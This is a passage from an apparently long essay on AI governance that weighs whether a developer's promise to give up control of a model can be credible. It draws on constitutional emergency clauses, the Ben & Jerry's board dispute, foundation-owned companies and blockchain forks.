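- When the power ends. By 2017, about 36% of constitutions set a time limit and let the legislature decide on extensions, nearly twice the share in 1979.
- Who reviews its use. A legislature can do this while the emergency lasts, whereas courts have often done so only afterwards. Only 15% of emergency provisions expressly forbid dissolving the legislature in the meantime.
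- Whether anyone may change the rules during the emergency.

In *Emergency Unamendability*, Albert and Roznai examine bans on amending a constitution during an emergency. They recall that George W. Bush's approval reached 90% after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a record for an American president. A leader that popular could make temporary powers permanent while few people were willing to object. A ban on amendments prevents this, but it also prevents a country from repairing a constitution that is making the crisis worse. This drawback matters less if the existing emergency clause already permits whatever is needed to stop immediate harm.

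### Whether law can limit an emergency

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, writing in the 1920s, denied that any such clause could work. In Owens and Pelizzo's summary, he argued that constitutional provisions alone cannot maintain order against a concrete danger. Somebody must have a "monopoly to decide" whether an extreme emergency exists and how to respond, including whether to suspend the whole constitution. For Schmitt, that person is the real sovereign. The argument is powerful because no drafter can foresee every danger. If an agreement lets a developer intervene after a "severe flaw", the developer has a great deal of power because it decides which flaws are severe.

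The American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a less sweeping case in *The Executive Unbound*, arguing that legislatures and courts lack the information and speed to second-guess a government in a crisis and usually get involved only after it has acted. In their view, elections and public opinion still constrain the executive, but law constrains it very little. They expect leaders to accept some limits voluntarily, for example by appointing independent people or political opponents, because a distrustful public will not give them the freedom they want.

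Schmitt is right that somebody has to judge whether there is an emergency, but that doesn't mean the same person must also act on the judgment or may keep judging indefinitely. A Roman consul who decided that Rome needed a dictator normally gave the power to someone else. Ackerman's thresholds limit how long a doubtful judgment can stand without wider support, so they don't require a definition of an emergency.

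One person also needs others to carry out a decision. Nomi Lazar argues in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* that even the most extreme constitutional emergency powers never make a state wholly subject to one individual's will, because laws and institutions are not the only constraints on power. For a developer, the other constraints include engineers who may refuse an order and customers who may leave. They can also work in the developer's favour, as when OpenAI's staff supported Altman against the board.

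The pandemic let researchers test Posner and Vermeule's claim in many countries at once. Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg found that courts, legislatures and regional governments often did constrain executives. In *Constitutional Courts in States of Emergency*, Gárdos-Orosz found a more mixed record in Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. All four constitutions allow constitutional review during emergencies, but the courts' performance and impact varied considerably. A formal right of review is therefore weak evidence that anyone will stop an abuse.

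Some scholars agree with Schmitt that emergencies escape the law but draw a different conclusion. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides the field into legalists, who want lawful and limited emergency powers, and extralegalists, who think serious crises require action outside the law. Poole (2008) discusses Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet's version of the extralegalist position, which he calls the "extra-legal measures model". In this model, officials who believe they must break the law do so openly, and the public decides afterwards whether to excuse or punish them. This keeps exceptional powers out of ordinary law and makes officials hesitate before using them.

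Under this approach, a developer's promise to give up control would have no exceptions, and the developer would face judgment if it broke the promise. That could work if outsiders could still take the system back. Judging the developer would be much harder if it had moved the system to its own machines, especially if its customers had come to rely on the new arrangement.

### How generous emergency powers have worked

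Bjørnskov and Voigt's Index of Emergency Powers compares emergency provisions in 351 past and present constitutions. Each constitution's score is the average of six components, each scaled from 0 to 1. Three measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who may declare it, who must approve it and what grounds are sufficient. The other three measure what the government gains, based on whether it can dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and censor the media or seize property. Ghana's constitution of 1957 scores 0.14 and Hungary's of 2011 scores 0.71. Democracies and autocracies have the same average, 0.31, so the text of a constitution is a weak predictor of how a government will behave.

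If emergency powers work as intended, governments with more of them should save more lives in a disaster. Bjørnskov and Voigt compared deaths from natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, using 1,511 yearly observations. They counted only disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand, and adjusted for factors including the number affected, population, income and type of government.

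*State of Emergency* found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive, the more people died in disasters, which is presumably the opposite of what the drafters hoped. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this pattern. Constitutions that made emergencies easier to declare showed no clear overall link with deaths, but they were associated with greater harm to basic rights. The most plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

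The design can't establish that the powers caused the deaths. Countries choose their constitutions, even if earthquakes strike more or less at random. A country with weak courts and a history of coups might give its president sweeping powers and also have unsafe buildings and poor hospitals. Bjørnskov and Voigt checked that disaster-prone countries had not written more generous provisions, and adjusted for earlier deaths, but neither step rules this out. The link between the powers and deaths was also about the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency, although those estimates were imprecise. If using the powers caused deaths, the link would probably be stronger where governments had declared emergencies.

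Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The states of emergency may not have caused the erosion, because a crisis can damage a democracy by itself, and a leader who already plans to weaken a democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency.

Neither comparison tests the claim that governments without adequate lawful powers will act unlawfully. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) comes closer. It examines 853 emergency declarations and classifies 115, or about 13%, as unlawful. A declaration was classified as unlawful if the government ignored the rules for making it, exceeded its emergency powers or kept the emergency in place beyond the maximum term. Unlawful emergencies were more likely where a second chamber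 of parliament had to approve them. This fits the idea that governments bypass a procedure that is too demanding, but an extra requirement also adds a rule that they can break.

During the pandemic, however, governments with broader emergency powers did not reliably stay within their legal limits. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that more permissive emergency provisions were associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. Democracies were also more likely than autocracies to have unlawful emergencies, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

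Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments with easier procedures declared more emergencies after natural disasters but not after political turmoil. Procedural hurdles may therefore matter least when a government thinks its own survival is at stake. *State of Emergency* reports that countries took longer to return to their previous condition where declaring an emergency gave the executive substantially more power. Both results favour a clause that limits what the holder of the power can gain, rather than one that relies mainly on making an emergency hard to declare.

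### A clause for suspending a model

Suppose a developer has handed a model to an independent council of nine members. The model runs on machines that several hosting companies own, and the council holds the keys needed to update it. A majority of the council can change anything about the model, but only after 30 days' notice. One Friday night, a researcher discovers that a simple request makes the model reveal confidential records from the hospitals that use it. Waiting 30 days is out of the question, so the agreement needs a clause such as this one:

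1. The council appoints three duty officers who have no financial ties to the developer. Any two may declare an emergency if they have written evidence that the model is causing serious harm, or is about to, and that waiting for an ordinary vote would make it worse.
2. The hosting companies then suspend the affected functions, or the whole model if they can't separate them. The officers may not order anything else.
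3. The suspension ends after 72 hours unless five council members vote to extend it by 14 days. Further 14-day extensions need six votes, then seven, then eight.
4. During the emergency, the council may install a repair if six members approve it and engineers independent of the developer have tested it. Nobody may otherwise retrain the model, move its weights or keys, replace council members or amend the agreement.
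5. Independent reviewers receive the complete records at once and publish their findings within 30 days of the emergency's end. Nobody may declare a second emergency over the same flaw without new evidence.

Two officers can sign the order that night, and the hosting companies can stop the leak within hours. The developer can supply evidence and propose a repair, but it can't declare the emergency, carry out the suspension or install anything by itself.

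Ackerman's thresholds need care here. When a state of emergency lapses, citizens recover their rights, but when a suspension lapses, a model that may still be dangerous starts running again. Once an extension needs eight votes, two council members can block it and let the model restart. The council should therefore give notice on the first day that it will hold an ordinary vote. No extension needs more than six votes until day 31, and by then a simple majority can keep the model off under the ordinary rules. The rising thresholds then push the council back to its normal procedure without forcing it to restart a faulty model.

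Small changes to the clause would let the developer regain lasting control, and each would look sensible to someone worried mainly about speed.

| Choice | A tempting change | How the developer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The developer's security team, which will often find flaws first | It declares an emergency whenever the council is about to decide against the company |
| Who acts | The developer's engineers, who know the model best | They install software that only they can maintain, or keep copies of the keys |
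| Separation of the two | One team declares and acts, to save time | Nobody outside the company has to agree before control changes hands |
| Scope | "All necessary measures" | It moves the model to its own machines, and moving it back would disrupt every user |
| Expiry | The suspension lasts until someone repairs the flaw | It delays the repair while users switch to its newer model |
| Review | The developer reports on the emergency afterwards | It leaves out whatever would justify taking the power away |
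| Changing the rules | The council may amend the agreement during the emergency | It persuades a frightened council to make the temporary powers permanent |

Who appoints the people holding an emergency power matters as much as how the power is worded. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (Talmon and Elem, 2026) describes how founding and allied organisations appointed four of the seven members of the Cardano blockchain's interim constitutional committee, enough to block any decision that needed five votes. If the developer in the invented case could appoint five of the nine council members, it could choose officers who would declare emergencies when it wanted them, and it could extend the first suspension without anyone else's vote.

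Even a well-drafted clause leaves the council dependent on people who understand the model. If only the developer's engineers can tell whether a repair works, the developer in effect decides when the suspension can safely end. The council would need to pay independent engineers to study the model before any emergency, which is expensive when an emergency may never happen. Keeping an older, safer version ready would also help, so that the hospitals don't have to turn to the developer's latest product while the model is off.

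The clause also relies on the hosting companies to carry out the officers' orders. If the developer owned the machines instead, the council might have to go to court to enforce its own clause.

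## Whether mission-controlled companies keep their promises over decades

A promise to give up control has to outlast the people who made it. AI companies are too young to show whether courts, trustees and directors can uphold such a promise, but other companies have tried for decades. Foundations in Denmark, Germany and Pennsylvania still control companies whose founders died generations ago, which supports the view that legal ties can last. Skeptics can point to the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a case where they failed.

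### Guardians who do too much

Most critics of Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation worry that these bodies will do too little to restrain the companies. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) accept this risk but argue that such bodies can also do too much. They study what they call self-appointed mission guardians, who choose their own successors and can override investors to serve a company's stated purpose. Investors can't dismiss these guardians for losing money, and nobody can reward them for success, because a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure. Guardians may therefore cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", harming investors and defeating their own purpose at the same time.

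The paper identifies only three companies that have combined mission guardians with investors whose interests clash sharply with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. It classes OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 as "double trouble", since it nearly wiped out investors and was followed by the departure of safety-minded researchers. The paper's other case of double trouble is Ben & Jerry's, the only one of the three with more than 20 years of history. Fried, a co-author, disclosed serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes discussed, so the paper's judgments about who was at fault call for some caution.

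### Two quiet decades at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for social causes as well as profit. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and accepted unusual limits on its own power to secure the deal.

Unilever would appoint Ben & Jerry's chief executive and control its finance and operations. But nine of the 11 board seats went to independent directors, who elected their own successors and could be removed only by a majority of their own group. These directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the brand's "essential integrity". They could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity, and they decided where the company's charitable donations went. The merger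 agreement also entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order if Unilever broke these terms.

The arrangement seems to have worked for about 20 years. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. If this account, which comes from the directors' later lawsuit, is accurate, Unilever gave up a saving because people it couldn't dismiss objected. The directors more than once considered suing Unilever during these years, but the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

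### The 2021 decision on Israel

Since the late 1980s, Avi Zinger had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. In July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022, because sales in the occupied Palestinian territories were inconsistent with its values. The independent directors had pushed for this decision over Unilever's objections. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", a statement the directors publicly disowned. Fried and Reiter point out that Israeli law forbids sellers from refusing customers because of where they live, so leaving the territories would in practice have meant leaving Israel.

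At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever very quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, and Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. Neither figure isolates the announcement's effect, because Unilever also published disappointing results at about the same time. Unilever's chief executive later resigned, but by then the company had also failed to buy a large consumer health business, and an activist investor had joined its board.

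In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by transferring to him everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew and Arabic brand names. Zinger's licence had been due to expire, but he now owned the business permanently, so the directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They sued Unilever the following week, and in December it agreed to a settlement that included $5 million for human rights groups and purchases from Palestinian almond farmers.

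Fried and Reiter think the guardians had too much freedom. They argue that the directors exceeded their mandate, since the company's historical mission had concerned issues such as sustainable farming and was "nonpartisan" under its articles. The same articles also referred to eliminating injustice in "international communities", so the directors had some basis for disagreeing. The negotiators in 2000 probably did not foresee the dispute, and a purpose broad enough to last for decades will usually allow similar ones.

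The episode can also be read as a case of guardians with too little power. The directors had the formal power to block uses of the trademark that damaged the brand, but Unilever transferred trademark rights anyway, and the deal closed before they sued. They could announce a decision but did not control the assets needed to carry it out. An AI company's safety committee would be in the same position if it declared a model unsafe and the managers responded by selling the weights to a partner.

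### How the independent board lost its members

The directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking their public statements on Gaza and withholding payments it had promised in the settlement. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, and said the trustees had resisted basic oversight. Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (2026) adds that an audit backed by Unilever found weak financial controls at the Foundation, which disputes the findings.

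In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in which it kept a minority stake. As it took over, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, including years already served, which removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. Magnum told the remaining independent directors to accept its code of conduct and other new conditions or leave. Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025) reports that the board called one of the documents they were told to accept an "allegiance pledge". By late January 2026, six of the eight serving directors had gone, and Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

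Ben & Jerry's filled three of the independent seats in August 2026. FoodBev Media's *Ben & Jerry's appoints three new independent directors to board* describes the new directors as experts in fields such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, so they may well care about the mission. But under the 2000 agreement the independent directors chose one another, whereas these three were appointed through a process the owner started after the old directors had left. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen called the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement. The company also signalled that it would replace the Foundation entirely.

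A court might still restore some of the directors' rights, but it has rejected most of their case. On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Stempel in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the Foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments in their own names. The judge also removed Ben & Jerry's itself from the case at Magnum's request, according to Mishra (2026) in *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*.

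The 2000 agreement is flawed because Unilever made its promises to Ben & Jerry's, a company it was about to own. If the directors can't speak for Ben & Jerry's in court, Unilever owns the party entitled to enforce those promises. Anthropic's trust has a similar weakness, because the right to enforce the trust agreement belongs to the company and its long-standing stockholders. A stronger agreement would name an outside enforcer and set aside money for its legal costs in advance.

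Customers haven't punished the owner either. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reports that the brand's sales grew 9% in the first nine months of 2026 and that its revenue exceeds $1 billion. It also reports that the Foundation says it will close by the end of the year, though Magnum disputes the Foundation's account. Cohen, who has no formal role in the company, is campaigning to free it from Magnum. If the owner can break the promise without losing in court or losing customers, the penalty L in the earlier inequality is close to zero.

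### The case for a kill switch

Fried and Reiter conclude that investors should avoid guardians they can't remove. They prefer an arrangement like Anthropic's original one, in which a large majority of stockholders could end the trust. They expect this power to work mostly as a deterrent, because guardians who know that investors can dismiss them will avoid decisions that nearly all investors oppose.

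Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the promise to the public weakens as guardians become easier to dismiss. A kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, which is what critics usually fear. Fried and Reiter reply that investors would hardly dismiss guardians who were acting against a real threat to humanity, since investors would be among the victims. That is plausible for a danger everyone can see, but much less reassuring for a disputed risk of, say, 2%, where investors would receive all the profit from going ahead and bear only a small part of the harm. In those cases the public most needs the decision to be made by someone without a financial stake.

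Their view also rests on little evidence. Even if the three companies were a random sample, two failures out of three would be compatible with a true failure rate between 9% and 99%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's trust hasn't faced a serious conflict with investors, and Fried told Gioino that the structure would need 10 or 15 good years before others might copy it. It isn't clear that outside investors could still use the switch, since the listing gave the founders most of the general votes.

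The three cases also depend on Fried and Reiter's decision to include only companies whose missions were sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start. That decision leaves out nearly all the mission-controlled companies that have lasted.

### Foundations that have kept control for generations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns or controls an ordinary business. Such foundations are common in Denmark, where they control companies including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. The foundation has no owners, so nobody can buy it. As long as it keeps a majority of the company's votes, nobody can take over the company without its consent.

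| Company | Who holds control | Outside shareholders | What the mission asks of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes | Yes | Income for a school for children from poor families |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that chooses most of the directors | Yes | Stability, and money for research and humanitarian causes |
| Bosch | An industrial trust with 93% of the votes | No | Income for a charitable foundation that holds about 94% of the shares |
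| Patagonia | A purpose trust with all the votes | No | Business conduct that fits its values, and money for environmental causes |
| OpenAI | A foundation that appoints every director | Yes | AI that benefits humanity, if necessary at the expense of profit |

The economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues have studied the Danish foundations for decades. Their paper *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) compared foundation-owned companies with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies had much more stable ownership, borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. According to a widely quoted figure from this research, about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, against about 10% of the others.

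Part of that gap probably has causes other than foundation ownership. Founders usually hand a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, whereas the comparison group includes many firms that were never likely to last. An acquired company can also disappear from the statistics without having failed, and foundations rarely sell. The figures are good evidence that foundations keep control for a long time, but weaker evidence that they make companies healthier.

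Foundation ownership doesn't appear to hurt a company's financial performance. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen did at least as well as other listed companies. This may seem surprising, because a foundation's board has no personal stake in profits and no shareholders who can replace it.

*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) offers part of an explanation. Foundation-owned Danish companies performed better when the foundation was more separate from the company's management, for instance when different people sat on the two boards. Foundation directors who are separate from management can judge it much as an ordinary owner would. OpenAI has chosen the opposite arrangement, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

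### Why these missions conflict less with profit

The main explanation is that the foundations need the companies to make money. The trustees who control Hershey must keep money flowing to the school, and would breach their duty if they chose directors who neglected profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation must provide a stable basis for the company's business and fund research, hospitals and humanitarian work, which requires dividends. A decision that makes either company richer normally helps its mission too, so the foundation and other shareholders mostly want the same thing.

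Bosch and Patagonia avoid the conflict by having no outside investors whom the mission could disappoint. This works for companies that can grow from their own profits, but it is hardly an option for a frontier AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for computers. A company without outside investors can still depend on others. The Mozilla Foundation owns the company behind the Firefox browser and has no shareholders to satisfy, yet most of Mozilla's revenue has come from Google, a much larger competitor that pays to be Firefox's default search engine.

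Fried and Reiter therefore argue that Hershey and Novo Nordisk should do little to reassure OpenAI's investors, because OpenAI's mission may require it to abandon profitable projects. For the same reason, the public can conclude from these companies only that a legal right to choose directors can survive for generations when the people who hold it have no wish to give up profit, not that anyone will use such a right to stop a profitable product.

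OpenAI's Foundation could also come to resemble the Danish ones. It owns about 26% of the company, while the Novo Nordisk Foundation holds 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital, and it plans to spend the proceeds on charity. Fried and Reiter note that directors who sit on both boards can steer this money to causes they favour, which gives them a reason to protect profits. If the Foundation comes to rely on OpenAI's earnings to fund hospitals and research, each decision to withhold a model will reduce the money for its own programmes. The nonprofit might then keep control for a century but do little to restrain the company.

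### When foundations use their power

Milton Hershey gave his shares in the chocolate company to his school's trust in 1918. In July 2002 the trustees announced they were considering selling their controlling stake, because Hershey stock made up more than half of the school's endowment. Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, offered about $12.5 billion for the company. Workers and residents of the town of Hershey protested, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a local court to block a sale. The court issued a temporary order, and in September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject the offers. Most of the trustees soon left the board, and the state passed a law that made future sales harder.

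Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, found that Hershey's share price rose by more than 25%, after adjusting for market movements, on news of a possible sale, and fell by almost 12% when the trustees abandoned the sale. They estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, part of which would have gone to the school.

The case shows that outside enforcement can work even when the people in charge want to end the arrangement. But the attorney general acted for local voters who feared losing their jobs, and the officials arguably protected them at the expense of the children the trust exists to help. Future generations and people in other countries also have an interest in how an AI developer behaves, but they can't vote in Delaware or California.

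The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power more directly in 2025. The company had lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen steeply. The Foundation wanted to replace much of the board at once, while the board preferred a slower renewal. The Foundation held about 77% of the votes, so the board could not have won a shareholder vote. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors announced that they would leave. In November shareholders elected the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, to lead the new board.

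Novo Nordisk's foundation and OpenAI's in 2023 both had a clear legal right to decide who ran the company, but only Novo Nordisk's got its way. It had replacements ready, and it wanted the company to compete harder, which gave employees and other investors little reason to resist. The dependence view predicts this result. Neither Hershey nor Novo Nordisk shows whether a foundation can make its company give up a lucrative product, which would be a harder test. Sørensen's double role also reduces the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen found useful.

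### Technology handed to neutral foundations

AI developers have already given some of their technology to nonprofits. In September 2022 Meta transferred PyTorch, a free software library for building and training AI models, to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the governing board. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools, to a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

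A transfer of this kind covers the project's name, websites and formal governance, since anyone could already copy the code. The main benefit of the transfer is that the original developer can no longer change the licence for future versions or withhold the name at will, so competitors can build on the project with less fear. Member companies fund the foundation through their fees, and companies still employ most of the project's programmers.

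*Igniting Innovation* (2024), by Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle, found that Meta's contributions to PyTorch fell after the transfer, while those of other companies rose. The increase came mainly from chip makers, who need PyTorch to run well on their hardware. Companies that mostly use PyTorch contributed about as much as before. Control therefore spread, but mainly to other large companies with a commercial reason to fund the work. Control of the Model Context Protocol changed less at first. Anthropic said the existing maintainers would keep running the project, and the protocol's founding engineers at Anthropic kept the final say on technical disputes.

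These promises are fairly credible, largely because keeping them requires little sacrifice. Meta and Anthropic benefit when more people use a common tool, and neither gave up any power over its own AI models by sharing one. The precedents would be stronger evidence if a developer had given a foundation something that directly earned the developer money.

The Ethereum Foundation has promised more, since it aims to make itself unnecessary to the system it helped create. Its money gives it less influence than one might expect, as it held only about 0.26% of all ether, Ethereum's currency, in October 2024, though it also pays researchers and some of the programmers who maintain the core software. In June 2025 it adopted a plan to cut its annual spending from about 15% of its treasury to 5% over roughly five years.

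The Ethereum Foundation's leadership has been less settled. In January 2025, after critics demanded a new executive director, Vitalik Buterin replied that he would decide the leadership himself until the Foundation had a proper board. He had therefore not yet given up that control, even if he intended to. Two co-directors took over in March. One of them, Tomasz Stańczak, announced in February 2026 that he would leave after about a year in the role, and the Foundation published its mandate to reduce its influence soon afterwards. The spending plan is better evidence than the mandate that the Foundation will give up influence, because a smaller budget makes developers less dependent on it, whoever leads it. However, the Foundation can still rewrite the plan.

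## Whether the threat of a split restrains founders

If the Ethereum Foundation abandoned its plan to give up influence, people who objected could copy Ethereum's software and records and carry on without it. Many blockchain developers count on this freedom to restrain leaders, because a leader who abuses control may end up in charge of a system that nobody uses. The threat of a split could therefore make a promise credible without a court or a trustee to enforce it.

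The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this kind of pressure in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it by complaining, voting or protesting (voice). Exit can strengthen voice, because leaders listen more carefully to people who could leave. It can also weaken voice, because the people who care most, and who would have been the most effective critics, are often the first to leave. Hirschman noted that a lazy monopolist may welcome a competitor that takes away its noisiest customers.

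Coin holders have little voice on many blockchains. Li, Xu and Duan (2023), in *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains*, studied three leading systems whose coin holders elect the validators. Almost half of the coins had never been used to vote, and some voters had enough coins to change a result alone. Most holders of such coins therefore have to rely on exit.

### What a fork needs

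Dricot and Pereira (2018), in *SoK*, describe an ideal they call perfect forkability, in which each side of a split works exactly as before except for the disputed rule, and every user belongs to both sides. Open-source code comes close because anyone can copy it along with its history.

The chat network XMPP was much further from this ideal. Customers of different providers could talk to one another until Google, the largest provider, left in 2013. Google's customers could still reach most of their friends, but everyone else had to open a Google account to reach friends who used Google. Anyone could still use the XMPP software, but that didn't help much because most people were already using Google.

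A working fork needs people to maintain the code, machines to run it, and users. It also needs a new name, though Dricot and Pereira doubt that this is a major obstacle, since a fork can call itself something like "Ethereum Classic" and claim the same heritage.

Users are hard to move because each wants to be where the others are. Suppose a network is worth 10 to each user if everyone is on it and 5 if half are, and a fork's better rules are worth an extra 2. If a share q of users leave, leaving is worth 10q + 2 and staying is worth 10(1 − q), so a user gains by leaving only if q is above 0.4. If everyone expects 30% to leave, everyone stays, although they would all be better off if they moved together.

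Many Twitter users faced this problem when they tried Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. They couldn't take their followers with them. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) found that on average only 5.99% of the accounts a migrant had followed on Twitter also moved. With q at 6% in the example above, better rules would have to be worth more than 8.8 to justify leaving, which is nearly as much as the whole network. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) attributes the incomplete migration to technical barriers and the connections users had built on Twitter.

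A blockchain fork avoids much of this difficulty because it copies everyone's accounts. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) explains that holders then own coins on both sides, so they can wait to see which side others prefer.

### Ethereum reverses a theft

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and had raised about $150 million. On 17 June 2016 an attacker took money from it by withdrawing the same funds repeatedly, which was possible because the contract paid out before updating the account's balance. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* puts the loss at nearly 4 million ether, or about $50 million. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) gives roughly $60 million, at a time when all ether was worth about $1.5 billion.

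The theft threatened more than the fund's investors. According to *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021), the price of ether fell by more than 35%. Ethereum also planned to give validators power in proportion to their holdings, which would have given a thief with around 5% of all ether great influence.

Volunteers used the same flaw to take some of the remaining money before the attacker could (Fortune, 2016). A week after the theft, Szilágyi (2016) asked the community in *DAO Wars* for its views on a change that would have frozen the stolen ether. Developers dropped that plan after researchers found a security flaw in it. They then proposed a hard fork, a change of rules that older software rejects, to move the money out of the attacker's reach.

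Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that neither the Foundation nor any other single entity could decide whether to fork. He also announced that a vote weighted by ether holdings would set the default in Geth, Ethereum's most widely used software. The count would take place about four days before the fork, because the attacker would soon be able to withdraw the money. Although the voters would decide the default, the Foundation's developers chose the question, the voting method and the deadline.

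In the vote, 87.28% favoured the fork, according to *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019). Buterin put turnout at 4.5%, a figure repeated in Finance Magnates' *Vitalik Buterin*. On these figures, holders of only about 3.9% of all ether voted for the fork.

The fork on 20 July, 33 days after the theft, moved about 12 million ether, including the money the volunteers had rescued, into a contract that repaid investors. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that roughly 85% of miners mined on the new chain. Users who wanted the old rules had to select an option in the new software. CoinDesk's *DAO stakeholders begin withdrawing their ethers* reports that investors withdrew about 43% of the money within hours.

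*The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes the reversal as an emergency intervention by a fairly small group of influential people. Miners, exchanges and users then ratified it by adopting it. This description fits the evidence better than calling the reversal a democratic decision. But the developers needed miners' cooperation, because nobody could force miners to install the software. The 85% probably overstates how many miners approved, because each had a financial reason to join whichever side looked likely to win.

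Dissenters kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. It still exists but is worth a small fraction as much as Ethereum. Ethereum's leaders knew some people would leave but reversed the theft anyway, and they kept the name, most of the developers and nearly all the users. The split may have made them more cautious, since Ethereum later refused to reverse other large losses.

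### Bitcoin's users refuse to follow

Bitcoin's dispute was about how many payments the system should handle. Miners add payments in batches called blocks, and the rules limited each block to about one megabyte. Many companies wanted bigger blocks so Bitcoin could handle more payments at lower fees. Many developers and users feared that bigger blocks would make it too expensive for ordinary people to run the software that checks the miners' work.

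In May 2017, 58 companies signed the New York Agreement. The signatories included miners with about 83% of the computing power that secured Bitcoin. They agreed to adopt SegWit, an upgrade that fits more payments into a block, and to double the basic block size limit within six months. Bitcoin's main developers were not party to the deal, and most of them opposed doubling the limit.

Some users had already announced that from 1 August their software would reject blocks from miners who didn't support SegWit. Only a minority ran that software, but miners who ignored it risked earning coins that part of the market would refuse. Miners signalled their support before the deadline. The threat may have hurried them, but they had also committed to SegWit in the New York Agreement, so its effect is hard to judge.

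The plan to double the limit had a clearer outcome. Its organisers called it off on 8 November, about a week before it was due, and admitted that they had not built enough consensus. Traders could already buy and sell claims to the coins a split would create, and they valued the bigger-block coins at a fraction of the existing ones. Miners earn their income in coins, so their 83% of the computing power was worth little unless users would buy the coins they produced.

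In Bitcoin's block size dispute, the threat of a split stopped powerful companies before they acted. But it left control of the rules largely with the few developers who maintain Bitcoin's main software. *Taxonomy of Centralization in Public Blockchain Systems* (Sai, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) lists the dispute among the problems that centralised governance has caused.

Another group that wanted bigger blocks had left on 1 August and started Bitcoin Cash, but most users stayed with Bitcoin. Dricot and Pereira note that Bitcoin Cash used a logo very similar to Bitcoin's and that some of its users called it the true Bitcoin.

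### Steem's community leaves its buyer

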